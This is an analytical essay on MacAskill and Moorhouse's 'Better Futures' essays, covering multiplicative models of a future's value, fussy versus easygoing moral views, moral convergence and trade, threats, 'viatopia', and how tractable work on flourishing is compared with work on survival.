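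History makes it easier to believe that a society could overlook something this large. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. A socialist, an environmentalist and an opponent of abortion would each name a different catastrophe happening today.

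These catastrophes can't all be real, since some of the views behind them contradict one another. The list is better evidence that people disagree about what matters than that any particular failing is enormous. But whichever view is right, a civilisation that ignores it would need some luck to satisfy it.

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against reading "a tiny fraction of the best" as "barren". The joy and freedom in common-sense utopia would be real, and could dwarf all the good people have enjoyed so far.

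### Multiplying the factors

A person can have good friends, enough money and work she loves, but also severe chronic pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that her wellbeing might be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives, even though pain is her only problem. They think the value of a civilisation may work in the same way, with factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity multiplied together.

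In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the factors are independent. With *N* of them,

average value of the future = (½)*ᴺ*

With five factors, the average is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them scores 0.48. (By the 99.99th-percentile standard that the essays use elsewhere, the best feasible score is about 0.64.)

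The model's assumptions matter a great deal. A wise and well-organised civilisation might do well on everything, so the factors could rise and fall together. Some strengths might also make up for weaknesses, in which case it would be better to average the factors than to multiply them. Keeping the same five factors and the 99.99th-percentile standard gives these results:

| How the five factors combine | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Futures at least half as good as the best feasible |
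|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 55% | 62% |

Assuming that the factors that make a future good are independent makes very good futures much rarer, but the average future falls far short even without that assumption. The assumption that the factors multiply matters more, because most futures in the model turn out well if people can trade a little freedom for a lot of happiness without ruining the future as a whole.

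*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a generally sympathetic blog post, argues that the model leads to too extreme a conclusion. With hundreds of factors, the average future would be 10⁻²⁰ times as valuable as a near-best one, which would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival. This objection overlooks how the essays define the best feasible future. With 66 factors, the average score is about 10⁻²⁰, but the best feasible score is also minute, and the average future achieves about 0.3 per cent of it.

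The post's other objection is harder to answer. If a factor can't go below zero, it can't represent a future full of misery, which would be worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two moral disasters would multiply to give a good outcome. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them unlikely. That is a reasonable way to limit an essay, but it means readers can't use the model to judge whether survival is worth having.

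### Easygoing and fussy views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. A moral view is *easygoing* if many likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and *fussy* if hardly any are, say fewer than one in a hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside futures in which people try harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

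Views that are linear in resources, such as the total view, are fussy. If twice the resources can always produce twice the value, a mostly great future has to use at least half of all reachable resources. If value-efficiency also has a fat tail, the future has to use those resources in very nearly the best way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a limit on value rarely makes a view more easygoing, and that whether it does depends on what the limit applies to. One might expect it to do so generally, since a modest civilisation could then come close to the limit.

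Suppose first that the levelling off applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is so large, and probably contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve that levels off is nearly straight over a very short stretch, so for human purposes the view is again approximately linear.

The limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good things, *g*, with bad things, *b*:

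- Separately: value = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*)
- Jointly: value = *f*(*g* − *b*)

Here *f* rises towards a limit. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to that limit. If a civilisation fills 10²² stars with good things, except for one star's worth of bad things, the value of the good things comes close to its limit, but the disvalue of the bad things is halfway to its own. So if goods and bads are valued separately, a future in which only one part in 10²² is bad still isn't mostly great.

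The joint version is easygoing, since a small amount of bad hardly matters when there is much more good. But suppose that a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by other galaxies of happiness. On this view, adding a single common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this very hard to believe, and they conclude that easygoing views are a small and unattractive minority.

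That is a fair criticism of the joint version. But on a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find that just as hard to believe, so if strange implications count against the joint version, they also count against fussy views like the linear one.

### What the low figure depends on

Measuring a future's value by gambles against extinction makes a large difference to how reducing extinction risk compares with improving the future. Someone who would give up a certain common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best future and extinction only if the best future had a 90 per cent chance is in effect valuing common-sense utopia at 0.9, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. If she also expects a future about that good, and puts the chance of survival at 80 per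 cent, removing the extinction risk raises expected value by 0.18, while perfecting the future raises it by only 0.08.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a gamble can be better in prospect and still be wrong to take, perhaps because it risks other people's lives. But many people wouldn't even *hope* for the gamble if chance, rather than a person, decided whether it happened. Their reluctance seems to be about what is good as well as what is permitted.

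The method also requires that people can rank any two futures. Adams doubts that anyone can do this when the futures contain entirely different people, so for him the calculation can't begin.

The most extreme figures depend on something close to the total view. A common-sense utopia around one star uses about one part in 10²² of the stars within reach, but leaving the rest unused is a loss on that scale only if value keeps growing as lives are added. On the average view, population size is irrelevant, and the shortfall depends on how much better individual lives could be. On a strict person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing. Someone who wants no extra people can still think that common-sense utopia achieves less than half of what is feasible, if the best possible lives are more than twice as good as the ones in it.

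Being unsure which view is right doesn't settle the matter. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an unbounded view values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded views value it at 0.8. With equal confidence in all three, the average is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53

which makes it mostly great. They object that this sum assumes every view has the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future. On the methods of comparison they find more plausible, the unbounded view has more at stake and so counts for more. They admit that the choice of method can reverse which plan looks best, and they draw no firm conclusion from it.

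### Whether people would come to aim at the good

People can hit a small target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people in the future would work out what is best and try to bring it about.

Today's agreement about useful things such as health and wealth may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Two people who set off from the same place in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people's moral views may likewise be close now and move far apart later.

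Past moral progress is also a weak guide to future progress. Much of it happened because people who suffered an injustice organised and protested. Chickens and people who were never born can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never object to it.

Far better advice, perhaps from superintelligent AI, would clear up many mistakes about facts and logic, but only if people wanted it. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Becoming rich may also not make people much more generous. By the essay's estimate, the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, but they give away about $50 billion.

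MacAskill and Moorhouse think that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so alien that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are none, nothing leads people who start from different values to the same conclusion. Even two convinced hedonists would have to agree on exactly which experience is best and what kind of mind should have it, and shared human preferences alone would be very unlikely to bring them to the same answer.

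This is a convincing case against near-unanimity on every detail, but a less convincing one against rough agreement, which is enough if the right view is easygoing.

### Trade between moral views, and threats

People who disagree might still all get most of what they want. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, and a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each side would see the result as close to ideal. Shulman and Bostrom's split between humans and super-beneficiaries has a similar result. Two groups can sometimes also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

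Trade works badly between groups that each want as much as possible of one very specific thing. Two sects that worship different gods have little to offer each other, since nobody can worship both at once, and either might find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist. The share of resources that people with the right view start with would then matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists might make up one in a hundred of those whose wants never level off. Altruists would then have a lot of resources, but far less than half the universe.

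Threats could undo the gains from even good bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources. He is worse off whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Researchers have published little about this, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

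*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade is important only if some people hold the correct view, others don't, and those who do have significant power. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a minority as small as one in a million, so this condition is less restrictive than it sounds when the minority's wants take few resources to satisfy. But it is a serious restriction when the correct view is linear, meaning that value grows in proportion to the resources used.

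According to the same post, people who expect no convergence should therefore try to make their own views prevail. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that advice. They estimate roughly that someone who started with a billionth of the world's power and multiplied it a hundredfold would add only about a millionth of the possible value. If thoughtful people do tend to converge, the future is worth far more to begin with, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a career spent improving it could add more than that.

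In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after considering reflection and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill introduces an aim for societies that don't yet know what the best future is. A viatopia is a halfway stage in which a society is on course for something close to the best future, even if nobody in it can yet say what that would be like. MacAskill compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where people may not know which way to go but know that it helps to climb to higher ground.

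MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but their descendants have usually found the result appalling. The other approach, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism", is to deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has some sympathy with it but thinks it gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together, as he expects will happen with superintelligent AI. People would have to decide, for instance, whether to hurry towards cures for disease or slow down and become wiser first.

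MacAskill now treats the *long reflection*, the period of safe debate that he and Ord had earlier promoted, as one possible form of viatopia.

His list of conditions overlaps a good deal with the four features that Bostrom named in 2013:

| Bostrom's features | Matching conditions in *Viatopia* |
|---|---|
| Far more technology and resources | Material abundance; scientific knowledge and technological capability |
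| Better solutions to global problems | Ability to avoid war and destructive competition; gains from trade |
| Better knowledge and judgement | Debates in which better arguments win over time |
| Values that stay uncorrupted or improve | Ability and motivation to reflect on one's values |

Both lists include technological capability as one means among several. A civilisation could be technologically mature without being a viatopia, for example under a dictator with no interest in reflection. It could also be a viatopia before it was mature, as long as it was safe and kept its options open.

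MacAskill also lists very low catastrophic risk and open options, which are much of Bostrom's reason for wanting the other features. The larger difference is that MacAskill pays more attention to how a society makes decisions. A world under a wise and benevolent ruler might have all four of Bostrom's features. But MacAskill told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2026 that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view, even after reflecting. He said that people who reach absolute power have often been psychopathic or sadistic, and that they have less occasion to reconsider their views because they have no equals to argue with.

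Two of his conditions are in tension. He wants many different futures to remain possible, but he also wants the arrangements that protect this variety to be hard to overturn. In the interview he compared the idea to the US Constitutional Convention, which set a process for making decisions and left the outcomes open. But a constitution still makes some outcomes more likely than others, so its designers can't entirely avoid taking sides.

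One reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that expecting "us" to agree on anything useful was itself utopian. Another asked whether a society should stay a viatopia for ever and never treat any answer as final. That would protect it from settling on a mistake, but if it never used its resources, it would never enjoy the future it was keeping possible.

### Whether anyone can do much about it

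MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because of low tractability, meaning that extra effort would bring too little progress. He and Trammell roughly guess that the problem of a mediocre future is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. The differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so work on flourishing would come out far ahead. They conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, apparently because they don't put much trust in the product of three guesses.

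There are good reasons to be pessimistic about tractability. One country or company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, but rules for distant galaxies or for the rights of digital minds need wide agreement. Many of these questions will arise late, when people may have much better advice and today's work may be irrelevant. Some improvements would also require sacrifices from people now alive, who might resist them.

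On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell say that work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked almost hopeless a decade ago, but that years of research and new organisations made it tractable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result. This is a good question, because a field can gain jobs and funding without lowering the risk.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that even if MacAskill is right that decisions made this century could have permanent effects, nobody can work on flourishing without knowing which effects would be good. A space treaty signed now might be worse than one that wiser people would have written later. MacAskill's proposals partly allow for this, since they include temporary agreements that governments would have to renew.

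In the comments on MacAskill's announcement of the series, one reader argued that flourishing is the safer goal, because survival could turn out to be bad if the future contains vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Another answered that preventing extinction is one of the few things that seem reliably good, while particular plans for flourishing can easily backfire. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them but leave humans powerless. MacAskill agreed with the first reader's central point and accepted that the second had a real counterargument.

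A questioner in Moorhouse's discussion thread doubted that humanity should aim at a small target. By the series' own estimate, humanity will probably miss it, so he suggested that it might be wiser to make steady improvements and settle for a very good society that people can reach. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who pointed out that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future, for instance by giving one person all the power and hoping for the best. He hopes both approaches will mostly support the same actions, such as preventing concentrations of power. Where they do, people can start work without first deciding how good the best future would be.
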